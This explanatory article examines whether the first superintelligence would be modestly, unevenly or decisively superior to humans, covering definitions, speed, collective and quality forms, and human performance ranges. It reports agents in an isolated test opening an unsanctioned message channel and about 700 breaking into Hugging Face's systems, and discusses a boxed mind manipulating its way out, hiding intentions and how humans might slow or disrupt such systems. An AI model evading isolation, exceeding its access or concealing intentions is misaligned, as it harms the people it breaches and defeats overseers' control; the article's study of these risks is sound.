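# Whether the first superintelligent AI would be only modestly or unevenly superior to humans

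## What counts as a modest, an uneven and a decisive superiority

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields of interest. No such system exists yet. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. People who expect AI to surpass humans disagree about what the first superintelligence would be like. It might be slightly better than the best people, far better at some things and worse at others, or so far ahead in everything that no human group could resist it.

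The AI models of late 2026 show what uneven superiority could look like. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Ten days after the release, the research company Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5.2 and two rival models on more ordinary work. Each model started five small businesses, with $1,000 for each and no human help. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* shows that all fifteen lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real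 Businesses for 77 Hours*, counted twelve sales in total, none by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the smallest losses.

The contrast is a bit unfair in both directions. Alpöge spent months steering Claude, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. And 77 hours is a short time for even a human shopkeeper to turn a profit. Fable's advertising is better evidence of a weakness, since 1.7 percent of clicks led to a purchase, compared with the 4 percent or so that Faisal gives as typical for businesses that people run. Models do much better in a simulated shop. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ran an imaginary vending machine business for a simulated year and finished with about $15,500 on average. Andon Labs thinks models are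 getting close to running a profitable real business alone, so the weakness may not last.

The other extreme is a system that no army or state could resist. In the essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) expected a superintelligence to develop new technologies quickly, including "weapons of all kinds", and to be extremely good at strategy and manipulating people.

People have more room for error if the first superintelligence is weak, because its owners could find out that it is dangerous by watching what it does, and they or a government could still stop it. If it is decisively stronger than everyone else, every precaution would have to be in place before anyone switched it on, because nobody could add one afterward. A ban that takes effect once a superintelligence exists makes sense only if the system is weak enough to stop.

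### Where the definitions set the bar

Part of the disagreement is about what "superintelligent" means. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine must be better by a wide margin ("far") and at every intellectual activity ("all"). But Good compared it with one person at a time, so a machine could meet his standard and still be less capable than a good university.

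Good's argument relied on the word "all" in his definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed people at only some activities might or might not start this loop, depending on whether machine design was one of them.

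Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, gave the subject much of its vocabulary, but his definition of superintelligence has varied. In the 2009 essay, he wrote of a machine with general intelligence, vastly better than the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". The definition Wikipedia quotes from him has "virtually all domains of interest", which leaves room for a few gaps. Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of Bostrom, quoted a third version with "many very general cognitive domains", and added that Bostrom concedes it is vague. A system with several serious weaknesses would fail the first definition but could meet the third, and a chess program, however strong, would meet none of them.

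Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction, use two terms where Bostrom uses one. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains both. "Superhuman" AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, but it may be only mildly smarter, and top humans may still win at a few tasks. "Superintelligent" AI vastly outstrips human intelligence, to the point where neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with it in any practically important domain. The book mostly uses the two words interchangeably, so a sentence from it about superintelligence may not refer only to the stronger kind. The distinction becomes important in the book's second part, a story of an AI takeover that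 begins with AIs only slightly smarter than people.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the most exact threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI). By its definition, an ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Such a group might be, for example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The system must beat such groups reliably, and in about a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that means doing better than 200,000 person-years of work in roughly one year.

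The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people with better tools can do more, so "humans" alone is not a fixed standard. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem. The imagined experts could not do that with 2010 technology and ten years to work. Genewein and colleagues also considered a different test, under which a system counts as ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the result. They decided against it, partly because it might set the bar a good deal higher still.

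Definitions of AGI also vary. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Anthony Aguirre, in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, uses it for a system at or above the level of top experts on essentially all of them. He points out that no human has that kind of intelligence, though a large group of experts would if they could be combined. A system that matched the best specialist in every field would therefore be an AGI by Aguirre's definition, but well past AGI by that of Genewein and colleagues. They would consider it "arguably" a form of superintelligence, even though it would fall short of what they call ASI.

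| Whose bar | Term | Compared with | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI | the median human | roughly equal | most cognitive tasks |
| Aguirre | full AGI | top human experts | equal or better | essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | superhuman AI | the smartest individuals | clear, perhaps mild | a wide range of hard tasks, with a few exceptions |
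| Good | ultraintelligent machine | any one person | far above | all intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 2009 | superintelligence | the best human brains | vast | every significant domain |
| Genewein and colleagues | ASI | tens of thousands of experts over ten years | better, in about a tenth of the time | virtually all tasks |
| Aguirre | superintelligence | collective human expertise | far above | all domains |
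| Yudkowsky and Soares | superintelligent AI | real-world groups of people | no contest | every practically important domain |

The order of the last few rows is debatable, but people use "superintelligence" both for a system mildly smarter than a gifted individual and for one that outdoes an entire research field, and the gap between those is very large.

### How far above, and in how many fields

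These definitions all combine height, which is how far the system surpasses people in a given field, and breadth, which is the number of fields in which it surpasses them at all.

Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* offers a useful scale for ability within a single field. A "par-human" system does about as well as most people. A "weakly superhuman" one beats all humans most of the time, and most humans all of the time. A "strongly superhuman" one beats everyone by a significant margin. An "optimal" one performs as well as the task allows, a grade meant for tasks like tic-tac-toe, in which no amount of intelligence can beat a careful opponent. Yudkowsky reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system that is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain.

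A single overall score doesn't show how broad a system's superiority is. If the best human scores 100 in each of ten fields, a system that scores 110 in every field has the same average as one that scores 200 in five fields and 20 in the other five, though an opponent would deal with the two very differently. The Legg-Hutter score, the formal measure behind the DeepMind definitions, has the same limitation. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight, and so ranks every possible system on a single scale of intelligence. But Genewein and colleagues warn that an actual system's abilities may well be "jagged" relative to human intelligence.

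Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI's abilities compared with those of humans. A jagged AI is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that look similar. Human ability is an imprecise standard for this comparison because people differ greatly in what they can do, and Aguirre concludes that there is no single "human level". He also expects that machines may have some abilities without the others that accompany them in people. If so, any AI that reaches the human level in one respect will be well past it in some others and short of it in the rest.

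Three invented systems show what the two measurements do. They can carry names, to keep them apart.

**Generalist** is slightly better than the best person at everything. It diagnoses illnesses a little more accurately than the best doctor and negotiates a little better than the best diplomat. Its superiority is modest because the margin is small enough that a large company or a government department could often still outdo it.

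**Savant** is unevenly superior to humans. It is decades ahead of every human mathematician and programmer, but worse than a competent shop manager at judging customers and keeping track of long projects.

**Titan** is far ahead of humans in every field, including planning, persuasion and weapons design. Its superiority is decisive because no human group, however well equipped, could compete with it or resist it.

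Only Titan is superintelligent by Good's definition or by Bostrom's of 2009. Generalist doesn't exceed humans by enough, and Savant exceeds them in too few domains. Savant might qualify under the looser wording that Wilks quotes, which requires superiority only in "many" domains. Yudkowsky and Soares would call Generalist superhuman. By the DeepMind definitions, Generalist falls between AGI and ASI. Those definitions require an AGI to be broadly capable, so Savant may not even be an AGI, despite outclassing every living mathematician, if it has enough weak spots to fall below the median human on many ordinary tasks.

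Generalist's classification is also less certain than it looks, because software can be copied. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. Fifty thousand copies of Generalist, each running at ten times human speed, might meet the DeepMind threshold if they worked well together, even if no single copy became smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's book, describes three forms of superintelligence, which a system can reach through speed, numbers or better thinking.

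Bostrom uses a separate term, decisive strategic advantage, for a lead in technology and other powers sufficient to achieve complete world domination. Whether a system has one depends on the world as well as on the system. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Titan, locked in a building without a network connection, would not have such an advantage until it got out. Generalist might gain one if its rivals were careless enough. The same EA Forum entry adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may have to be safe from every present and future attack. An AI that wiped out itself and most of humanity would never have held a decisive strategic advantage.

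### Which disputes survive once the bar is fixed

Two forecasters can expect the same events and still disagree about how superior the first superintelligence will be, because they define superintelligence differently. Both might expect one company to build something like Generalist in 2028 and another to build something like Titan in 2031. The forecaster who uses Yudkowsky and Soares's lower bar would say that the first superintelligence will be only modestly better than people, while the one who uses their higher bar would say that it will be unstoppable.

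A "modest superintelligence" is nearly a contradiction under the DeepMind bar, because a system that outperforms an entire research field on virtually any task is far better than any individual. A system just over that bar might still lose to a coalition of states, since humanity as a whole is larger than a research field and has better technology than it had in 2010. Modest superiority is the natural first case under the lower bar, which only requires a system to be better overall than the best individuals. If AI improves in small steps, the first system to pass that bar will only just pass it.

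If a superintelligence must excel in virtually every field, a system qualifies only once it has caught up in nearly all of its weak fields, and by then it may have been improving in its strong ones for years. Genewein and colleagues argue similarly that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects. The more uneven the progress, the further ahead a system will be in its best fields when it meets a broad definition. Someone who expects AI progress to stay uneven for a long time may therefore have to accept that the first superintelligence, strictly defined, will be overwhelming in much of what it does. They can also argue that the dangerous system will arrive earlier, while it still has gaps and nobody yet calls it a superintelligence.

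Definitions cannot settle how long the gap between Generalist and Titan would last, whether abilities will rise together, or how large a lead an AI would need to beat eight billion people who own all the factories and weapons. The length of the gap matters because three weeks would leave almost no time to react, while thirty years would leave time for new institutions.

People give four main answers to these questions. The first is that the first superintelligence will be decisively superior, because whatever makes a machine better than the best humans will make it far better, in every field at once. The second is that it will be modestly superior, and that human organizations will still be able to match it for some time. The third is that it will be uneven, with gaps that people could use against it. The fourth accepts that the lead may be modest but denies that this makes people safe. Yudkowsky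 and Soares take this view when they call superintelligence "plausibly overkill", because they think an AI would not need to be that smart to cause human extinction.

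## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Machines could outdo people by thinking faster, by working in very large numbers or by thinking better, and people's chances against them would depend on which. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human ability that runs at a much higher speed. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he found it hard to say exactly what. He implied that a dog's mind, run so fast that it lived through a thousand years, would never arrive at a human insight unless somebody rewired it first. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the future.

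Even the weak kind worried Vinge, though the engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine such a machine and use its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about ten years to plan for every five minutes that passed outside. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to release.

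In the chapter *Forms of superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing thinking system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

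These definitions set very different standards. A collective superintelligence has to outperform companies, universities and states, since Bostrom counts all of those as collective intelligences. A speed superintelligence only has to outperform one person, so its advantage could be modest or overwhelming, depending on how much faster it runs. At a hundred times human speed, a mind that never slept would work as many hours as about 440 people with ordinary jobs, which a large company could match. To do 200,000 person-years of work within one year, as the DeepMind threshold would require, a single human-level mind would have to run about 46,000 times faster than a person.

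Bostrom expects each form to be good at different things. Speed superintelligence helps most with tasks that require a long series of steps, each dependent on the one before. Collective superintelligence helps most with tasks that can be split into parts and checked separately, or that need many perspectives and skills. Quality superintelligence is "in some vague sense" the most capable form, because it might solve problems that no amount of speed or numbers could. Bostrom uses "direct reach" for what a system can do as it stands, and "indirect reach" for that plus whatever it could do after building something better. He argues that all three forms have equal indirect reach, since any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others.

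The equal indirect reach of the three forms is of limited use for comparing them with humans, because Bostrom concedes that present-day humanity has the same reach, provided that it can eventually build some form of superintelligence. He expects a superintelligence of any form to produce the other forms sooner than people could, so anyone who wanted to exploit the weaknesses of an AI that was only fast or only numerous would have to do so before it developed the other forms.

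### How much a faster mind could get done

Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is an emulation, a software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. He writes that with a million-fold speed-up, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours times a million is about 913 years, so the figure is about right for a mind that never rests. It is too low if "work" means full-time jobs, because eight million hours is about 4,000 years of full-time work. He also writes that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would see a dropped teacup drift toward the carpet for several hours. That is a bit too long, because a cup that falls one meter lands in 0.45 seconds, which such a mind would experience as an hour and a quarter.

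Whether an AI could think much faster than a human depends partly on how its hardware compares with neurons. By Bostrom's figures, neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles per second, which is ten million times faster. But this compares single components, and a brain makes up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar comparison but assumes that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural operation, which still leaves the transistors about ten thousand times faster. A thousand may be too few. A participant in the reading group behind *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that a great deal happens inside a neuron, where genes switch on and proteins change state, and nobody knows how much of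 this contributes to thought.

That objection applies most strongly to a faithful copy of a brain. An AI that works differently doesn't have to reproduce the insides of neurons. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can already take in several books in seconds, which is about the reading speed Bostrom had attributed to an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed.

The more serious limit is the part of a job that nobody can hurry. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 go to thinking and 10 to waiting for an experiment. A mind that thinks a hundred times faster finishes the thinking in 0.9 days, but still waits for 10. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it goes about nine times faster, not a hundred. In general, if p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is the factor,

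total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, if thinking makes up a fraction p of the time a task takes, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole task becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. As s grows, this overall speedup approaches 1/(1 − p), which no thinker can exceed without increasing p.

| Share of the work that gets faster | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
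|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |

In the second row, going from a hundredfold to a millionfold speed-up gains almost nothing. The value of speed therefore depends mostly on how much of the work is pure thought. A mathematical proof is nearly all thought, but a new drug has to be tested in patients over several years, as another participant in the reading group observed. Genewein and colleagues count "real time" among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence. Faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments on weather, living bodies, economies or societies, unless a simulation can replace them with enough precision. Building things also takes time.

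This argument's weak point is that it treats p as fixed. A scientist with a thousand years to think between experiments would choose better experiments and need fewer of them. Bostrom also expects a fast mind to avoid slow work where possible, by working mainly with digital objects or using very small tools, since small limbs can move faster than large ones. These methods would raise p, though it's hard to say how far. For weapons, factories and vaccines, the slow share will probably stay large enough that a mind a million times faster gets results far less than a million times faster. Slow steps offer less protection against hacking and remote persuasion, since a computer network responds in milliseconds, although people still take minutes or days to read a message and act on it.

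### Copies, and the cost of getting them to cooperate

Bostrom illustrates collective superintelligence with MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time, and he thinks new ideas would appear extremely fast.

One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion doubted that a million times more people would produce a million times more science. By this participant's count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by roughly as much, so the total number of advances stayed about the same. The count relies on four lists of important advances, and such lists may include only a limited number of entries per century, however much science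 gets done. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One of them asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which seems a good question. Still, nobody in the exchange defended the claim that scientific output would grow in proportion to population.

Extra AI copies might do better than extra people, because digital minds have advantages that no human group has. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow with computing power. These advantages correspond fairly clearly to Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, though Genewein and colleagues don't make that connection.

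| Advantage of digital minds | What it allows | Form it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster, or along more lines at once, on more hardware | Speed |
| Working memory and memorization | Keeping far more in mind, and memorizing large parts of the internet | Perhaps quality |
| Independence from any one computer | Moving to better hardware, possibly while running | Speed |
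| Lossless replication | Copying a system along with everything it has experienced | Collective |
| Sharing of experience | Training every copy on what one copy went through | Collective |

A company that needs another good human engineer has to find one and wait for that person to learn the job, but it could copy an AI engineer along with its experience. Bostrom adds that copies could share a goal and so avoid the office politics and private ambitions that slow human groups down. He imagines a billion copies that pool their memories every hour. However, Genewein and colleagues warn that watching a recording of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make them. They also cite an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. An AI that can exchange information without that limit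 might never develop comparable abstractions.

The economics paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), *Organizing Intelligence*, gives a way to think about how large a group of copies could usefully get. It separates competence, which is how good a worker is at the tasks themselves, from coordination, which is how well the worker's output holds up as the group grows. In a small group, each new member raises output per head, because people can specialize. Later the cost of keeping track of one another takes over. In the paper's worked example, output per head peaks at a group size of

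1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the group's average coordination score. The 1.75 is a number the economists picked for convenience, so only the pattern matters. Specialists with a score of 0.75, the paper's stand-in for ordinary people, work best in groups of six. A score of 0.9 allows 16 or 17, and 0.99 allows 174. At a score above 1 there is no best size, and every new member makes the others more productive.

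Imas and colleagues call an AI "supercompetent" if it exceeds every human at the tasks but hasn't crossed that threshold of 1. A "supercooperative" AI has crossed the threshold but doesn't exceed the best humans at every task. They reserve "artificial superintelligence" for a system that does both. In the example, supercompetent copies still work best in groups of about seven, as people do, while supercooperative copies can have modest skills and still merge into one giant firm that takes over a large market. Testing a single copy could therefore give a badly misleading picture of how superior the first superintelligence would be. A system that looks only slightly better than a person, like Generalist, might be far more dangerous in large numbers than a much more capable system that can't work with its own copies.

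People's one remaining advantage in the model is that their skills differ. Six coders who can barely write and six writers who can barely code each have a competence of 1.8 alone, but mixed teams of them reach 5. Copies of one AI all have the same strengths and gaps, so mixing them adds nothing. Imas and colleagues show that human teams can therefore outperform an AI that is more capable than the average person.

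Current AI agents coordinate rather badly, judging by the studies that Imas and colleagues collect. Teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks across one set of benchmarks, and in another, adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. Both results date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, but more recent evidence also suggests that agents coordinate badly. In September 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, and the rest to single agents that can work on one problem for a long time. OpenAI's researchers find that agents trained in groups tend to end up working side by side and ignoring each other.

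In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were taking a cybersecurity test, supposedly in isolation, when they discovered a storage area they could all access. They used it as a message board and exchanged some 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test would score them. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues present this as a failure because the agents weren't doing their assigned tasks. But to anyone who might have to fight such a group, 700 agents that organize an attack over a channel nobody gave them look worryingly capable of cooperation, although an opponent could exploit their shared false beliefs.

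Even a real discovery by a large group of agents could be weak evidence of coordination. If a thousand copies of a model searched DNA databases for a day and found an enzyme that no biologist knew about, they would have done 24,000 hours of searching, or about twelve years of full-time work for one person. But databases are easy to divide among searchers who hardly need to communicate, and Bostrom expected any collective to be good at this sort of task. The copies would have supplied only the labor if people had told them where to look.

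### Whether better thinking is just faster thinking

Bostrom describes a quality superintelligence as at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He argues that speed and numbers can't explain the gap between people and animals, since some large animals probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. Without particular mental abilities, above all for complex language, people might be just another species of ape. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who think normally in most respects but cannot recognize a simple tune. There may be other talents that all humans lack, and that nobody misses because nobody has ever had them.

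A well-known argument in computer science suggests that the distinction is empty. Bostrom himself made it in *Genius dogs*, a mailing list post of October 1997 (Bostrom, 1997). He reasoned that anyone of normal intelligence can carry out any computation, given enough scrap paper, time and patience, and that whatever a superintelligence does is also a computation. A person who followed the right program could therefore do the same, and if the person ran fast enough, the result would be a superintelligence. He thought that even dogs could do this. In his example, twenty poodles learn to press the correct paw in response to colored lights. They are then uploaded to a gigantic computer, where they work through the program step by step and correct errors by majority vote.

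Yudkowsky (1997) replied within hours that Bostrom was "entirely incorrect". He argued that the program would be superintelligent whether a human, a dog or a robot carried out its steps. He thought Bostrom was looking for the intelligence in the wrong place, and compared this to a mistake by the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, and concluded that such a system understands nothing because the man doesn't know Chinese.

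Yudkowsky seems right about this, and his answer also applies to Vinge's dog. A sped-up dog living as a dog has no human insights, and if it executes a clever program, the insights that result aren't the dog's. The scrap-paper method would also be very slow. One low estimate in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion is that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. A person who completed one operation every ten seconds would need about 317 million years to reproduce one second of thought, or 317 years with a millionfold speed-up.

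Someone also has to work out which program to run. One participant in the reading group imagined giving a monkey an impossibly fast computer. The monkey would know that it wanted unlimited bananas, but not how to make the computer provide them. A human would do better, though perhaps not well enough to get everything they wanted. Working out which procedure to carry out is closer to what people mean by intelligence than the ability to carry out any procedure, which is common and easy to obtain.

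Unlike a fast dog, a fast human-level mind could look for better programs, as people do. People took only decades to design AI systems that outperform them at many tasks. A mind with centuries of thinking time each day could presumably do the same, which is Bostrom's point about indirect reach.

Speed and quality overlap in intermediate cases. Sorting a list of a million items with a crude method takes about a trillion comparisons. A good method takes about 20 million, so switching to it is equivalent to using a computer 50,000 times faster, and the advantage grows with the length of the list. Perhaps the clearest difference between speed and quality is that a faster computer speeds up everything by the same factor, while a better idea can give a tenfold gain on one problem and a billionfold gain on another. Genewein and colleagues make a related point about search. Simply trying more possibilities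 on faster hardware fails in nearly every realistic field, and most progress has come from better ways to decide what to try.

A larger working memory might be one route to higher-quality intelligence. People can keep only four or five items in mind at once, and Bostrom suggests that a machine with more room could grasp intuitively what we have to work out with pen and paper. A participant in the reading group questioned whether the extra room would take only a little more computation. If a mind has to consider every possible order of the items, five items give 120 orders and nine give 362,880.

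Bostrom expects quality to be irreplaceable on problems with many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone can check separately. His example is Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, which took one genius and which no group of lesser writers could have produced. He adds that some kinds of strategy may belong in this group, though he doesn't claim to know whether they do. If they do, humans couldn't close the gap by adding more generals and analysts. If strategy instead depends mostly on information, patience and supplies, large organizations have a much better chance.

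### Which form would come first, and how people could resist it

The strongest systems of late 2026 don't fit any of the three definitions. They read and write far faster than people, but a speed superintelligence has to do everything a person can, and these models still fail at running a shop. Their developers can run thousands of copies, but the copies cooperate poorly. Their proofs of famous open problems in mathematics are the best evidence of quality superintelligence, although a proof alone doesn't show whether the model had an idea no person could have had or tried more ideas than any person had time for. Of the four categories in *Organizing Intelligence*, "supercompetent" is the closest, but even that overstates their ability outside their best fields.

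Speed and numbers will probably arrive early and together. Once a human-level system exists, its developer can copy it the same day, and the writer Holden Karnofsky has estimated there would be enough hardware for hundreds of millions of copies. Good coordination could take longer, since the copies would share any flaws that make the original bad at working with others. Quality is the hardest to predict. It could come last, produced by a large, fast workforce of AI researchers, or it could come from a new training method before agents have learned to cooperate at all. Studies that Imas and colleagues cite found that adding agents yields roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer, which is some reason to expect individual agents to improve before teams do. Genewein and colleagues expect progress along several paths at once. Bostrom thinks a collective could also turn into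 a quality superintelligence if its members became integrated enough to form a single mind.

People could weaken a speed superintelligence without understanding its thoughts, by removing hardware or lowering the clock speed. A mind that ran 100 times faster than a person would be no more capable than a person if it were slowed by a factor of 100. But it would be hard to react in time. If an operator needs ten minutes to reach the switch, a mind at 10,000 times human speed has the equivalent of ten weeks to prepare, and it may have moved to another computer by then. Signal delays would help the operator a little. To a mind sped up a millionfold, a signal to the other side of the world would seem to take as long as a flight does now, so Bostrom expects very fast minds that work together to gather in the same building, which would make them easier to find.

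The natural way to attack a collective is to disrupt its coordination. In the example from Imas and colleagues, lowering the coordination score from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the best group size from 174 to 16 or 17, without harming any member. Governments could try this by cutting connections, limiting messages or planting false reports. It would probably work less well than it does against an army. Copies with the same goals and memories can guess what the others will do, and the agents in the July incident found a channel that wasn't supposed to exist. But a trick that fools one copy is likely to fool the rest.

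Neither method would do much against a quality superintelligence. Running it more slowly delays its ideas but doesn't make them worse, and it has no teams to break up. Removing all its hardware would still work if people realized in time that they needed to, but hiding its intentions until it was too late is the kind of strategic problem it might be best at. Genewein and colleagues point out that any intelligence still has to act on incomplete information and needs time, energy and materials to build things. A quality superintelligence may therefore depend on factories that humans run, even for plans no human could have thought of.

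## The case for a broad and decisive superiority

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom all expect machines to far surpass people in every field that matters. In 2009, Bostrom thought that human-level AI might take anywhere from a couple of decades to centuries, but that the step from there to superintelligence would probably be much quicker.

The case for expecting the first superintelligence to be decisively superior rests on three claims. The first is that human abilities span a narrow part of the range of possible minds, so a machine that surpasses an ordinary person will soon surpass the best one. The second is that biology limits brains in ways that don't apply to machines, so there is no reason to expect machine ability to level off near the human level. The third is that one general ability underlies many skills, so a machine that surpasses humans in that ability will surpass them in nearly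 every skill. If all three are true, a system like Generalist would exist only briefly, if at all, before a system like Titan replaced it.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* places the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a scale of intelligence that continues far to the right. In everyday life, people picture a scale that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky argues that these two are close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and a few "engine tweaks" may account for the difference between them. A chimp's brain differs from both by much more, and Yudkowsky thinks a chimp couldn't tell the two men apart.

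The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had been reserving the right end of the diagram for things like a computer the size of Jupiter. He admits that science fiction gave him this picture and that fiction isn't evidence. His better argument for room above Einstein is that evolution shaped human brains for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, not for physics. No physicist comes close to having an important insight every five minutes, sixteen hours a day, which would be 5,760 a month.

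Yudkowsky and Hofstadter may have been measuring different things. Einstein can be close to the village idiot in brain design and still far ahead in what he achieves. Neither distance determines how soon a machine that matches the village idiot will match Einstein, since that depends on how much work engineers need to do to improve it. In *The range of human intelligence*, the research group AI Impacts treats performance and engineering effort separately.

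The range of human performance looks wide. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one round of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these people were already better than average at the work. AI Impacts concedes that training, or a mix of unrelated skills, might explain such gaps better than general ability does.

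The similarity of human brains doesn't show that designing a better one would take little engineering effort. It is much easier to make a machine worse by breaking a random part than to improve it by adding one. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so some people would be less able than others even if designing a better brain were very hard. AI Impacts gives an extreme example. A brain-dead person often has nearly the same brain architecture as a healthy person, but an engineer who had built the equivalent of a brain-dead person would still have almost all the work left to do.

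### How long machines took to cross the human range

History is a more direct test than anatomy. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts found that chess programs took 49 years to cross that range. The first complete program, in 1957, seems to have played like a human beginner, with a rating of about 800. In 2006, a program called Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating of any human.

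In the same series, Grace (2020) estimates more than 30 years for Go, up to AlphaGo's win over the top-ranked player in 2017. Korzekwa (2020) estimates about 20 years for StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, though only to the level of a strong professional. AI Impacts' page on English draughts, or checkers, gives about 38 years, based on data the group considers somewhat unreliable. The end date also favors the machine, since the program Chinook became world champion in 1994 when its opponent withdrew after six draws because he had cancer.

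Image recognition went much faster. Five untrained people tried to label pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, for AI Impacts' page on it (2020). Their median score was 81 percent. A program first beat that in 2012, and by 2015 another had an error rate of 4.5 percent, slightly better than a trained human's 5.1 percent.

| Task | Years from first attempt to human beginner | Years from beginner to top human level | Dates of the crossing |
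|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | 49 | 1957–2006 |
| English draughts | under 10 | about 38 | about 1956–1994 |
| Go | up to 19 | more than 30 | before 1987–2017 |
| StarCraft | about 0 | about 20, to professional level | 1998–2018 |
| Image recognition | more than 14 | 3 | 2012–2015 |

If the range of human ability were narrow, machines would have spent most of their history below it and then crossed it quickly. That happened only in image recognition. The first chess program already played at the bottom of the human range, and programs took half a century to reach the top.

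One likely reason for the difference is practice. Everyone has practiced seeing since birth, so even untrained people score close to the best human, and a machine has to improve a lot before it matches any of them. A beginner at chess has hardly any relevant skill. If this is right, the human range is narrow for abilities that nearly everyone has, such as seeing and talking, and wide for those that few people master. Research, engineering and military planning, which an AI would need to overpower a state, are more like chess.

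Progress can also stall just below the highest level of performance. On AI Impacts' page about diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs, Johnson describes a 1996 algorithm that caught 88 percent of cases, while specialists averaged 82 percent. But it correctly cleared only 84 percent of healthy eyes, while specialists cleared 95 percent. No algorithm matched specialists on both measures until late 2016. Johnson puts the gap at about ten years, but those dates are twenty years apart and cover only the final stage of progress to specialist level. Poker programs took 18 years to go from above average to unbeatable at one simple form of the game, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

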